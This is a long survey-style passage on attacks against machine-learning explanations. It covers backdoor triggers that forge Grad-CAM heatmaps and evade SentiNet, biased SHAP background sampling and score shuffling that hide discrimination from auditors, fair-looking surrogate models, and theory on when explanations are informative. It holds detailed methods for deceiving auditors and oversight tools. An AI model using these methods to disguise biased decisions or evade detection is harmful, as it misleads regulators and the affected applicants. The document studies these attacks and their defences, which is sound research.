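| Target explanation | Gradient | Grad-CAM | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, prediction unchanged | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Four triggers, each with its own shape, prediction unchanged | 0.49–0.50 | 0.05–0.15 | 0.04–0.13 |
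| Square, prediction changed | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Random pattern, prediction changed | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Inverse heatmap, prediction changed | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Original heatmap, prediction changed | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

In the attacks on the prediction, the manipulated models classified at least 99.6% of triggered pictures from other classes as automobiles. Their accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between 91% and 92%, close to the original model's 91.9%, so a routine accuracy test would not reveal the attack.

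Plain gradients resisted the inverse heatmap and the four separate shapes. Noppel and colleagues explain that gradient heatmaps consist of scattered bright points, so it is hard to make them highlight a large continuous region. The four shapes did appear clearly when the attacker used mean squared error instead of structural dissimilarity as $\mathrm{dsim}$, but accuracy on the triggered pictures fell to about 85%.

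Gradient explanations offered no protection in a test on Android malware, where each explanation ranked an app's features. The trigger was a set of ten rare web addresses, which an attacker can add to an app without affecting how it works. The model classified every malicious app with the trigger as harmless, and the ten features ranked most important matched the attacker's list of common harmless features 99.9% of the time. For apps without the trigger, 88% of the top ten features stayed the same.

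Triggers can also defeat security tools that rely on explanations. SentiNet looks for tampering by cutting out the region that Grad-CAM highlights and pasting it onto clean pictures to see whether it changes their predictions. For an ordinary trigger, which affects only the prediction, the cut-out overlapped well with the trigger, and a classifier using SentiNet's measurements detected triggered pictures with at least 97% accuracy. When the trigger changed the prediction but the model kept the original heatmap, the overlap nearly vanished and accuracy fell to at most 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

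A model trained to fool one explanation method usually did not fool the others, though attacks tended to carry over slightly between Grad-CAM and the propagation method. Comparing explanations from several methods might therefore expose a trigger. But the attacker could include several methods in the training loss, which Noppel and colleagues left for future work.

The attacker may not need to control training. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, describes a composite attack that poisons the training data so that a trigger changes the model's prediction. A small perturbation of each triggered input then forges its explanation.

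### Adversarial training as a defence

Adversarial training trains the network on attacked inputs with their correct classes, whereas smoothing repairs the explanation without changing the network. In *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (2026), Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology tested whether adversarial training also protects Grad-CAM explanations. They again used ResNet20 and CIFAR10, and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255. The attacker knew the network's weights, took 500 steps per image and retuned the attack for every defended network.

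The target heatmap showed a square. Seven people judged which heatmaps were close enough to it for the attack to count as successful, and the researchers used those judgements to set the threshold. The table covers three standard forms of adversarial training (PGD-AT, TRADES and MART), which train only against attacks on predictions, and two earlier defences designed for explanations (ATEX and CRC).

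| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered images | Fooled explanations, prediction kept | Fooled explanations, both attacked | Accuracy, both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0% |
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 35.1% |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 31.5% |
| MART | 74.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 38.0% |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 30.8% | 22.2% | 3.7% |
| CRC | 77.2% | 38.4% | 31.1% | 1.3% |

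Standard adversarial training, which doesn't use explanations, almost eliminated the false square. It also worked against attackers who had no target and only tried to change the heatmap as much as possible. When these attackers kept the prediction fixed, training reduced the mean squared difference between the attacked and unattacked heatmaps from 0.33 to about 0.02. Hahnemann and colleagues don't know why training on predictions protects explanations so well.

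The predictions remained vulnerable. When the attacker targeted both the prediction and the explanation, the network still misclassified more than 60% of the images, so a user could receive a nearly unchanged heatmap with a wrong answer. Even without an attack, the defended networks got between one in five and one in four images wrong, compared with one in twelve before the defense was added. For many uses, that loss of accuracy outweighs the benefit of stable explanations.

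One defence reduced accuracy less. Hahnemann and colleagues extended each standard method to penalise changes in the explanation, and trained the extended versions on attacks that alter explanations. Their extension of TRADES, trained on attacks that keep the prediction, let through only 0.2% of such attacks and classified 88.1% of unaltered images correctly. But when an attacker also targeted the prediction, this network classified only 3% of images correctly. With the corresponding extension of PGD-AT, attacks succeeded in altering 99.9% of explanations. The extended methods generally took about six times as much computing time as the standard ones.

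These results cover one explanation method and one small network, tested on 32-by-32-pixel images. Hahnemann and colleagues expect them to hold for larger images and networks, but left that test to others because of the computation required. The experiments also cover only small perturbations of the input, whereas a trigger can change a few pixels by any amount. An attacker who installs a trigger during training also has no reason to train the network to resist it.

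## Can an explanation be steered without retraining the model?

A provider that changes neither the model nor the applicant's record must still decide how to produce the explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) lists four things the provider can choose: the explanation method, its parameters, the reference data the method compares the applicant with, and the exact shape of the model's decision boundary, which separates inputs with different outcomes. The provider fixes the boundary when it picks a model to deploy, but can still choose the other three afterwards.

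This freedom does little harm when both sides want the same thing, as when a company builds diagnostic software with the doctors who will use it. Bordt and colleagues call a context adversarial when the two sides have opposing interests. For example, a bank that expects a discrimination claim has a reason to prefer whichever explanation is hardest to contest.

### Four methods, one person

Bordt and colleagues trained an income model on the Adult census data that was right for 87% of test cases. They explained its prediction for one person with LIME, two versions of SHAP, and an attribution derived from DiCE counterfactuals. One version of SHAP gave a large score to the person's age, while DiCE attributed the prediction mainly to capital gains. The person was among the first six in the test set, so the researchers did not have to search for an extreme case.

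None of the methods malfunctioned. Each measures something different, so a bank can pick whichever gives the most convenient result.

A single method can give the provider as much choice. On German Credit, which has 20 features, DiCE found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual. Even if the provider must report only the nearest one, it can still choose how to define "nearest". Suppose an applicant could get a loan either by raising her income by 3 units, or by raising it by 2 and cutting her debt by 2. The bank would report the first option if it measured distance as the sum of the changes (3 versus 4), but the second if it used straight-line (Euclidean) distance (3 versus $\sqrt{2^2+2^2}\approx 2.8$).

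Researchers can rule out some choices, such as methods whose output hardly depends on the model, and have proposed principled defaults for the width of LIME's neighbourhood. Many plausible options remain, and Bordt and colleagues argue that nothing in the model determines which is correct. They compare the problem to clustering, where two reasonable groupings of the same data can differ without either being wrong.

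### Choosing whom to compare the applicant with

SHAP's reference data is its background sample. For a linear model with weights $w_i$, SHAP with spliced background values reduces to

$$\phi_i=w_i\,\big(x_i-\mathbb E[X_i]\big),$$

so each score depends directly on the background average of that feature. Let a bank's score be 3 points for being a man plus 1 point for every £10,000 of income. A woman who earns £30,000 scores 3. The table explains her score against three backgrounds.

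| Background | Share of men | Mean income | Average score | SHAP, gender | SHAP, income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 50% | £40,000 | 5.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Women only | 0% | £40,000 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| Better-paid women | 0% | £55,000 | 5.5 | 0 | −2.5 |

Every row is calculated correctly. Gender scores 0 against a background of women because it can't explain a difference between two women. But replacing the first background with the second lowers the average score from 5.5 to 4, which an auditor who knows the true average would notice. The third background restores the average and makes income appear to explain everything.

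Bordt and colleagues show a similar effect in an artificial dataset of two population groups. They explained the prediction for the same member of one group twice, first comparing it with that group alone and then with the whole population. The attribution moved almost entirely from one feature to another.

### A biased sample that passes a statistical check

In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge and colleagues turn this freedom into an attack on an audit. The auditor already has the model's outputs for everyone in the company's data, divided by group, and can see that one group does better. The company replies that the gap comes from legitimate features, such as strength in a job that involves heavy lifting. To check, the auditor computes SHAP scores for the gap itself, by averaging local scores over pairs of people from the two groups:

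$$\hat\Phi_s=\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{x\in S_0}\sum_{z\in S_1}\phi_s(f,x,z).$$

Here $S_0$ and $S_1$ are samples of $M$ people from the disadvantaged and the favoured group, and $\phi_s(f,x,z)$ is the sensitive feature's score for person $x$ when the background dataset contains only person $z$. The attack therefore falsifies the explanation of a difference between groups rather than the explanation of one person's prediction. The company supplies only the samples, for privacy reasons. Sampling is also normal practice, and the SHAP library, for example, draws 100 rows at random from a larger background dataset.

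The company draws $S_0$ honestly and cheats on $S_1$:

1. For each member $z^{(j)}$ of the favoured group, it computes $\hat\Phi_s(z^{(j)})$, the score that the sensitive feature would get if that person were the only one in the background.
2. It gives each person a probability $\omega_j$ of entering the sample, chosen to minimise

$$b\sum_j\omega_j\,\hat\Phi_s(z^{(j)})+\lambda\,\mathcal W(\mathcal B,\mathcal B'_\omega),$$

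where $b$ is $1$ or $-1$, matching the sign of the honest score, so that the first term pulls a negative score up and a positive one down. The Wasserstein distance $\mathcal W$ measures how far the model's outputs would have to shift, on average, to turn the honest background $\mathcal B$ into the reweighted one $\mathcal B'_\omega$.

3. It repeats this for many values of $\lambda$, draws 100 samples for each, and runs the auditor's tests on them. It keeps the weights that shrink the score most among those that the tests rarely flag.

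Everyone in $S_1$ belongs to the favoured group, so in the linear example gender would score $-3$ for a woman compared with any man, and no reweighting could change that. The attack needs a model in which gender matters more in some comparisons than in others. Suppose gender scores $-0.4$ when she is compared with half of the men and $-0.1$ when she is compared with the other half, and both halves have the same distribution of outputs. A representative sample gives an average of $-0.25$. A sample with 10% from the first half and 90% from the second gives $-0.13$, and its outputs look like those of a representative sample.

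The auditor runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions of outputs, and a Wald test, which compares their averages. Laberge and colleagues set the tests to raise a false alarm on at most 5% of honest samples. They ran 46 attacks on neural networks and two kinds of tree-based model, with 200 people in each sample. The attacks reduced the size of the sensitive feature's score by a median of about 90% on COMPAS and a bank marketing dataset, and about 50% on Adult and Communities and Crime, where the most successful attack on each dataset also reached 90%. In one Adult example, gender moved from the most negative score to the sixth most negative.

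The tests consistently failed to detect the fraud, though they did catch an earlier attack by Baniecki and Biecek, which evolves artificial background rows. Laberge and colleagues use only real people's records and keep the model's outputs close to the true distribution, and the tests examine only outputs. An auditor with the full records could also compare incomes or ages, but in this scenario the company withholds them. Their attack targets one sensitive feature at a time and applies to SHAP with spliced inputs. Laberge and colleagues leave on-manifold Shapley values for future work.

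### Reassigning scores among people

Someone who controls only a model's outputs can change who receives them. In *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks*, Yuan and Dasgupta imagine a broker that hosts another company's model, which ignores gender. The broker has no access to the model's training data, but it sorts each batch of scores and reassigns them to favour men. In the "dominance" attack, men get all the highest scores. In the "swapping" attack, the broker goes down the ranking once and, whenever a woman is directly above a man, swaps their scores.

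| Applicant | Model's score | After dominance | After swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Tom | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mia | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Sam | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The average is 0.6 in every column. If Eve's gender is hidden, SHAP averages the outputs for a batch of spliced copies that includes men and women, and the broker's reshuffling leaves that average unchanged. If her gender is revealed, all the copies are women and there is nothing to reshuffle. Revealing gender never changes the average, so gender's Shapley value is exactly zero.

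However, whether SHAP reveals the attack depends on how the software groups its queries. When all of Eve's features are known, every copy is identical to Eve, so the wrapper returns the model's 0.9. The feature scores then explain an output of 0.9, although she received 0.5. If the software instead starts from the score she received, the feature scores must account for the missing 0.4. For a linear base model, Yuan and Dasgupta show that the protected feature gets exactly the difference between the altered and original scores, here $-0.4$.

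Their experiments also gave mixed results. In a dataset of 500 graduate applicants, research experience was the protected feature. One pass of swapping left it with almost no attribution under SHAP or LIME, but linear SHAP detected it. On German Credit, dominance over the whole ranking made gender the top feature for 67.1% of people. The share fell to 1.7% when the broker reshuffled only the top 15% of the ranking. This narrower attack still does damage where only the top candidates matter, as in hiring.

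The auditor could easily expose the broker by submitting Eve's record both alone and in the batch, since she gets 0.9 alone and 0.5 in the batch. Yuan and Dasgupta accept that consistency checks can help, but point out that some systems, such as those that rank candidates, have looser consistency requirements.

Khan and Khan use reshuffling for the opposite purpose, to make unequal outcomes look equal. Their software goes down the ranking repeatedly. Wherever a member of one chosen group is directly above a member of the other, it swaps them with a set probability. A second version moves people down by a random number of places. On a diabetes dataset, ten passes with a swap probability of 0.25 cut the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions from 0.47 to −0.01, and the SHAP score for gender was close to zero. But a second fairness measure, which compares the groups' rates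 of true and false positives, worsened from 0.03 to −0.26.

Both versions always move the same group down, so they can close a gap if that group starts ahead, but they widen it otherwise. This would explain why most settings widened the gap for a neural network on German Credit where that group started behind, in one case from −0.06 to −0.14. If the attacker controls only the logging or reporting of scores, a case Khan and Khan allow for, the audited record is false. But if applicants actually receive the reshuffled scores, their outcomes have become more equal by the first measure.

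### A simpler model that looks fairer

The provider can also explain its model by showing a surrogate, a simple model that imitates it. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, search for surrogates that imitate an unfair model closely but look fair. Their surrogates are rule lists, sequences of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the case. The search minimises

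$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement}+\beta\cdot\text{unfairness}+\lambda K.$$

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the surrogate and the model give different answers. Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions, $K$ is the number of rules, and $\beta$ sets the weight given to appearing fair. The software lists 50 candidates for each setting, and the provider can pick any of them.

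A surrogate can look much fairer than the model and still match most of its decisions. Suppose a model approves 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. A surrogate that copies the model's decisions except that it approves ten more women halves the gap, from 20 percentage points to 10, and still agrees with the model on 95% of people.

Aïvodji and colleagues built surrogates for random forests and, from those at most half as unfair as the model, chose the one that agreed with it most often. On the Adult dataset, the gap between men and women fell from 0.13 to 0.058, with 90.8% agreement. An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature in the model but the least important in the surrogate. On the COMPAS records, the gap between racial groups fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but the surrogate agreed with the model only 74.8% of the time, which is too low for a convincing explanation.

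They also made surrogates for single decisions, the case closest to LIME. They took 2,634 women in Adult whom the model had rejected and whose neighbourhood in the data showed a gap between men and women. For each woman, they looked for a rule list that also rejected her but treated similar people more equally. With $\beta=0.9$, they found one with no unfairness for every woman. However, this requirement is easy to meet, because a rule that rejects everybody agrees with her rejection and treats men and women identically.

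*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) repeated the global attack on four datasets with four kinds of model and four definitions of unfairness. Logistic-regression surrogates more than halved unfairness while keeping agreement above 96% on bank marketing, 92% on Adult, 90% on credit-card defaults and 81% on COMPAS. The surrogates performed about as well on people they had not been fitted to. They often worked for other models too. One that agreed with a neural network on 95% of Adult cases agreed with three other models on 93% to 95%. High agreement is therefore poor evidence that a surrogate reflects the model's unfairness, even when an auditor measures agreement on new people.

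Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring the risk for a particular model by computing the range of unfairness among all surrogates whose agreement with the model exceeds a given level. That range was wider on Adult than on COMPAS, which is consistent with the attack being easier on Adult.

### Searching for a convenient model

The remaining choice is the decision boundary. A provider can look for a model whose true explanations suit its interests, so it doesn't need to give false ones. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear model and a random forest on diabetes records. The two agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP scores could differ considerably even for patients who got the same prediction from both. Counterfactuals were no more stable across models, and on German Credit, fewer than half of those that worked for a tree-based model also worked for logistic regression.

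In *X Hacking*, Sharma and colleagues automated the search. For each of 23 public datasets, they used a standard random forest as the baseline and looked for a model that was at least as accurate but no longer ranked the baseline's most important feature in its top three by average SHAP score. They first ran ordinary model-selection software, which considers only accuracy, for an hour per dataset. On about a third of the datasets, none of the more accurate models met the goal, but on a similar share almost all of them did, so an analyst with no agenda could easily have published one.

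A search that optimized for both accuracy and a low SHAP score found a suitable model within an hour for 15 of the 23 datasets, and in under six minutes for 14 of them. The sign of an effect could also change. In a heart-disease dataset, some models more accurate than the baseline made greater height look protective, while others made it look like a risk factor or showed no linear effect.

In a longer experiment, Sharma and colleagues tried to reduce the scores of 92 features, the four most important in each dataset. For 20 of them, neither a guided nor a random search found an acceptable model within 12 hours. Simulations suggest this is because a model can shift credit away from a feature only if other features carry the same information. If all the features are independent, the scores can't change without a loss of accuracy.

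A SHAP score found this way may describe the chosen model correctly, but it misleads a reader who takes it as a fact about heart disease or as evidence that any accurate model would ignore height.

### Where honest choice ends

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, call fairwashing a structural risk of all post-hoc explanations rather than a pathological attack. The experiments support this insofar as every provider must make choices that change the explanation, even if it doesn't mean to deceive. But some of these practices involve lying. A company that presents a reweighted sample as random has lied about how it drew the sample, and a broker that reshuffles scores has lied about whose model produced them. An auditor with the records could in principle prove either lie.

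A provider can prefer DiCE to SHAP, or a random forest to a linear model, without any such falsehood. Whether the choice is honest or manipulative then depends on how the provider made it. A bank is honest if it settles on a method and a background for stated reasons and reports whatever they show. If it instead computes ten explanations and releases the mildest, it has manipulated its reader, even if the released explanation is identical. Sharma and colleagues compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and publish only the one with a statistically significant result. They suggest the remedy used against p-hacking, registering the analysis plan in advance, provided that the plan covers the whole range of models and settings the software could try. Registration only helps if the provider has not already run the search in private.

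A regulator could prescribe the explanation method, its parameters and the background data, leaving the provider to choose only the model. Bordt and colleagues doubt that an examiner could object to an architecture that predicts well. They go further and argue that an examiner must be able to query the model to check that explanations relate to it at all, and could use that access to measure different groups' approval rates directly, without relying on any explanation the provider selected.

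## When does an explanation carry no information?

Falsifying an explanation does the most harm when an honest one would have been informative, but for many models even an honest explanation tells the reader nothing. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) proposed a mathematical test for this in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. In November 2026 they revised it and renamed the paper *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* By their test, the common methods have no explanatory content unless the reader already knows that the model is simple in some respect, or the explanation makes a definite claim about a whole region of inputs. This applies even to a developer debugging their own model.

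### Which models does an explanation rule out?

The test treats an explanation as evidence about which model the provider is running. The reader starts with a class $\mathcal F$ of models that they consider possible, for instance all decision trees that ask at most three questions in a row. They then learn the prediction $f(x_0)$ for one input, followed by its explanation $\mathcal E(f,x_0)$. Each piece of evidence may shrink the set of possible models:

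$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\},$$

$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}: \mathcal E(g,x_0)=\mathcal E(f,x_0)\}.$$

Some predictions have several correct anchors or counterfactuals. For those methods, $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ contains every model for which the given explanation would be correct.

An explanation is trivial if $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ and $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$ are the same, and non-trivial if it rules out at least one model. To be informative, it must also restrict the model's outputs on other real inputs. An explanation is uninformative if, for every model $g$ in $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$ and every number $n$ of random inputs from the data, $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ contains, with probability 1, a model that gives the same $n$ outputs as $g$. It is informative if, for some $g$ and $n$, there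 is a positive probability that no model in $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ matches $g$ on all $n$ inputs.

The explanation "the model refused your application because its output was 'refuse'" is trivial. It is true and depends on the model, so it is perfectly faithful, but it only repeats the prediction. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) make a similar point in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* about explanations that approximate the model by a simple rule within a region around the input. If that region shrinks to the input itself, a constant rule matches the model without error but adds nothing to the prediction. Explanations that ignore the model are also trivial, such as the applicant's largest feature value or a plausible but invented story.

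The gradient of a decision tree is non-trivial but uninformative. A tree's output is constant between its thresholds, so the gradient is zero at almost every input. A zero gradient rules out only trees with a threshold exactly at one of the applicant's values, such as an income of £31,250, so a tree with the threshold a penny higher remains possible.

### Slopes of straight and wiggly lines

Gradients are most useful for linear models. If a reader knows that a one-feature model is linear, with an output of 5 at $x=2$ and a gradient of 2, they can work out that the model is $f(x)=1+2x$ and compute every other prediction, such as 21 at $x=10$.

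Suppose instead that the reader knows only that the model stays within 0.001 of some straight line. One such model is

$$h(x)=1+2x-0.0005\,\sin\!\big(24000\,(x-2)\big).$$

Its output is still 5 at $x=2$ and almost exactly 21 at $x=10$, but its slope at $x=2$ is $2-12=-10$. Someone who saw only the gradient might infer that the output falls steeply, when it rises over any distance large enough to matter. A different wiggle could have produced any other slope at that point, so the slope carries no information about the underlying line.

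The proof for differentiable models in general uses the same trick. Choose any model $g$ that agrees with the prediction, and $n$ other random inputs. With probability 1 none of them coincides with $x_0$, so there is a small ball around $x_0$ that contains none of them. Now alter $g$ only inside that ball:

$$\tilde g(x)=g(x)+\frac1k\,\sin\!\big(k\,(\nabla f(x_0)-\nabla g(x_0))\cdot(x-x_0)\big)\,\varphi(x).$$

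The function $\varphi$ equals 1 at $x_0$ and falls smoothly to 0 at the edge of the ball. The added term is zero at $x_0$, so the prediction there is unchanged, but its gradient at $x_0$ changes the model's gradient from that of $g$ to that of $f$. The altered model therefore has the required explanation and still gives the same $n$ outputs as $g$.

Capping the steepness of the models does not prevent this, because the slope can still change arbitrarily fast from one point to the next. The reader also needs a cap on curvature. If the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, then

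$$\big|g(x)-g(x_0)-\nabla g(x_0)\cdot(x-x_0)\big|\le\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|x-x_0\|^2 .$$

Suppose the model's output for an applicant is 0.6 and rises by 0.2 per unit of income, and $\beta=0.1$. If the applicant's income increases by one unit, the output must lie between 0.75 and 0.85.

A provider can supply such a cap along with the explanation. Günther and colleagues call an explanation locally stable if it comes with a radius $r$ and a number $\delta$ such that the explanations of any two inputs within $r$ of $x_0$ differ by at most $\delta$ times the distance between those inputs. A locally stable gradient is informative even if the reader knows only that the model's steepness is bounded. The guarantee has to apply to the model that makes the decisions, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues' softplus smoothing limits curvature in a copy of the network used only to produce explanations.

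### Why SHAP can be empty although it looks further

It may not be surprising that a gradient is uninformative, since it depends only on the model's behaviour in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood. But SHAP scores are also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even though SHAP queries the model far from the applicant and averages over the whole background.

Suppose there are two features, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the applicant is at $(0.3, 0.6)$. SHAP with spliced inputs keeps at least one of her values in every query, except when it treats both features as unknown. Her scores therefore depend only on the model's average output and its outputs along the lines $x_1=0.3$ and $x_2=0.6$. Because the features are continuous, a random person shares neither value exactly and so lies on neither line.

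A deep tree can put each of $n$ other people in their own tiny box and give each any output, without changing either line. This may shift the average, but changing outputs elsewhere in the tree can correct it. For example, if the boxes contain 1% of the population and their outputs rise from −1 to 1, the average rises by 0.02. Lowering the output by 0.04 for half the population restores the average, and the applicant's SHAP scores are the same as before.

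The result holds even for the models that SHAP handles best. A generalized additive model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, and SHAP recovers the contribution of each one exactly:

$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb E[f_j(X_j)].$$

But if the function for age is a deep tree, it can jump anywhere, so you can't infer anything about the score for age 33 from the score for age 32.

SHAP becomes informative if the reader knows enough about the model's structure. Suppose a model uses only income and gives a single output for each of two equally common income bands. An applicant in the lower band gets an output of 1 and a SHAP score of 0.75. Local accuracy implies that the average output is 0.25, so the output for the upper band must be −0.5.

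The proof for trees of limited depth also relies on the average. Such a tree has a limited number of leaves, which are the boxes in which its output is constant. If fitting a sample requires all of them, the tree's average can't be adjusted and may differ from the average implied by the scores.

### Data along a diagonal

SHAP can be empty even for simple models if real inputs occupy only part of the input space. Suppose two features are each either low or high and, in real data, always match. Half the population is low on both and gets −1, and the other half is high on both and gets 1. Let the model output $a$ for the impossible combination (low, high) and $b$ for (high, low). For someone who is high on both, the SHAP scores are

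$$\phi_1=\tfrac12+\tfrac{b-a}{4},\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12-\tfrac{b-a}{4}.$$

| $a$, output for (low, high) | $b$, output for (high, low) | Score of first feature | Score of second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

All three models treat every real person identically. Günther and colleagues prove the general result for a grid with any number of cells. If all the data lie along the diagonal and the reader already knows that the average output is zero, SHAP scores place no restriction on the outputs there.

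This explains why off-manifold attacks on SHAP are possible. The real decisions determine only the sum of the scores. The provider can change the individual scores by setting $a$ and $b$ without affecting anyone, and the scaffolding attack does so with its harmless model.

On-manifold Shapley values can't be manipulated through $a$ and $b$, but they are no more informative here. As in the earlier loan example, they split the credit equally whatever the model does. If the reader already knows the average, the scores follow from the prediction, so the explanation is trivial and adds no information.

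### Anchors, counterfactuals and the full set of results

A perfect anchor, which has a precision of 1, rules out every model that treats some share of the rule's region differently. It is informative for models of any complexity, as long as the region contains a positive share of the population. If the precision is below 1, a deep decision tree can make any finite list of people exceptions to the rule. Ribeiro and colleagues' software accepts a precision of 95%, so the anchors it finds generally lack the guarantee of a perfect anchor.

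Counterfactuals can also be strong or weak. A strong counterfactual specifies the model's decision throughout a neighbourhood, so it is informative even for complex models. A weak one specifies the decision at only a single point, which leaves a complex model's decisions at nearby points unconstrained.

Extra knowledge can extend what a counterfactual reveals from a single point to a region. If the decision threshold is zero, the model's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the provider discloses the score at the counterfactual, then everyone within a radius of that score divided by $L$ around the counterfactual gets the same decision. With a score of 0.4 and $L=2$, the radius is 0.2.

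Finding the smallest change to one feature that would reverse a decision is not enough to make an explanation informative. Suppose a bank could prove that an applicant's nearest one-feature counterfactual is a rise in income from £30,000 to £45,000. This determines the decision only for people who match the applicant on all features but one, and when features are continuous, the share of such people in the population is zero.

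| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with bounded slopes; polynomials of any degree; linear functions with tiny wiggles | Linear functions; functions with bounded slopes and curvature; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
| Locally stable gradient | – | Differentiable functions with bounded slopes |
| SHAP with spliced inputs | Trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth; functions on a grid with data along the diagonal and a known average | Trees of limited depth; functions on a known grid with data throughout |
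| Anchor with precision below 1 | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Perfect anchor | – | Trees of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | Trees of any depth; all continuous or differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth; functions with bounded slopes, if the provider discloses the score |
| Strong counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth; all continuous or differentiable functions |

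Collecting more explanations usually does not help. Given gradients at a thousand inputs, the proof still works by altering the model in a thousand tiny balls that don't overlap. A thousand applicants define more lines with SHAP, but a randomly chosen person's data still lies on none of them.

Anchors that are uninformative separately can be informative together if they overlap. Suppose one anchor is that a bank approves people who earn over £30,000. It covers 20% of the population with 95% precision, so 1% of the population meets the rule but is rejected. A narrower anchor, for people who earn over £30,000 and are under 25, covers 10% with 90% precision, so again 1% of the population meets the rule but is rejected. Everyone who earns over £30,000 and is rejected must therefore be under 25, so the two imperfect anchors together give a perfect one for people who earn over £30,000 and are 25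 or over. The 2025 version of the paper claimed that uninformative explanations remain uninformative however many are combined, and the revision corrects this.

### Uninformative and misleading explanations

An explanation can be uninformative without misleading anyone. For example, telling people that they were refused because the model's output was "refuse" teaches them nothing, but it doesn't give them a false belief either.

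In this framework, an explanation can mislead a reader only if it is false, the reader reasons badly, or the reader starts from a class $\mathcal F$ that doesn't contain the real model $f$. If $f$ is in $\mathcal F$ and the provider computed the explanation correctly, then $f$ is also in $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$, so anything the reader validly deduces is true. For example, someone who assumes that the wiggly function $h$ is linear will read its slope of −10 as a complete description and get almost every other prediction wrong. The same slope is merely uninformative to someone who knows about the wiggles.

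Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) describe a more realistic case in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. A bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. It tells her to increase the balance to $14,000, which is a correct counterfactual. She decides to earn $5,000 more a year and save it, reaching the target at 34. Her plan assumes that a higher income or balance can't hurt, and that being two years older won't matter. She may also assume that the advice would work for similar people.

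The counterfactual guarantees none of this. If the decision boundary is jagged, the bank could refuse her again at 34, even though its explanation was true at the time. Günther and colleagues use a jagged boundary from a random forest as an illustration. Random forests are an ordinary type of model for tabular data, so the problem can arise even when the bank is honest.

One proposal is for providers to attach an explanation card that states how far the advice reaches. In an example using a decision tree trained on German credit data, the explanation advises a refused applicant to open a savings account and save 100 marks. The card adds that any larger sum will also do, that the advice no longer holds if the applicant opens a checking account, and that housing and other credits make no difference. It warns that a new job or additional dependants may change the outcome. It also states that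 the same reason and advice apply to similar applicants under 26.5 who have no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings. These statements make a weak counterfactual informative by turning it into a claim about regions.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg point out that a provider's simple rules may mislead even when they closely match the model in the regions they cover. For example, a rule that correctly predicts refusals from postcode could draw attention away from race.

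### Can an attribution answer a particular question?

Readers usually want to know something specific, such as whether a higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether attributions can answer such questions. Its theorems apply to any method that satisfies completeness and linearity, as SHAP and integrated gradients do. Completeness is the same condition as SHAP's local accuracy. Linearity requires that, in a model that is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

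Two models, A and B, each take a single feature $x \geq 0$. Model A is $f(x)=x/2$. Model B is $f(x)=x$ up to $x=1.5$ and $f(x)=3-x$ beyond that. Both output 0 at the baseline $x'=0$ and 1 at the applicant's value $x=2$, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1. A small increase in the feature helps the applicant under model A and hurts the applicant under model B, but the reader can't tell from the score which model is in use.

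The general theorem treats the reader's problem as a statistical test between two hypotheses about how the output varies when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$, for example that it rises or that it falls. The reader sees only the attribution and may also toss a coin. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. For every complete and linear method,

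$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1 .$$

A reader who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin already achieves a sum of 1.

The theorem assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the range in which the feature varies, which is normal for an all-black image or a background of real people. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as ReLU networks of reasonable size are. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes it elsewhere until the feature gets whatever score is required. The wiggle proof for gradients instead changes the model near the applicant and leaves it alone elsewhere.

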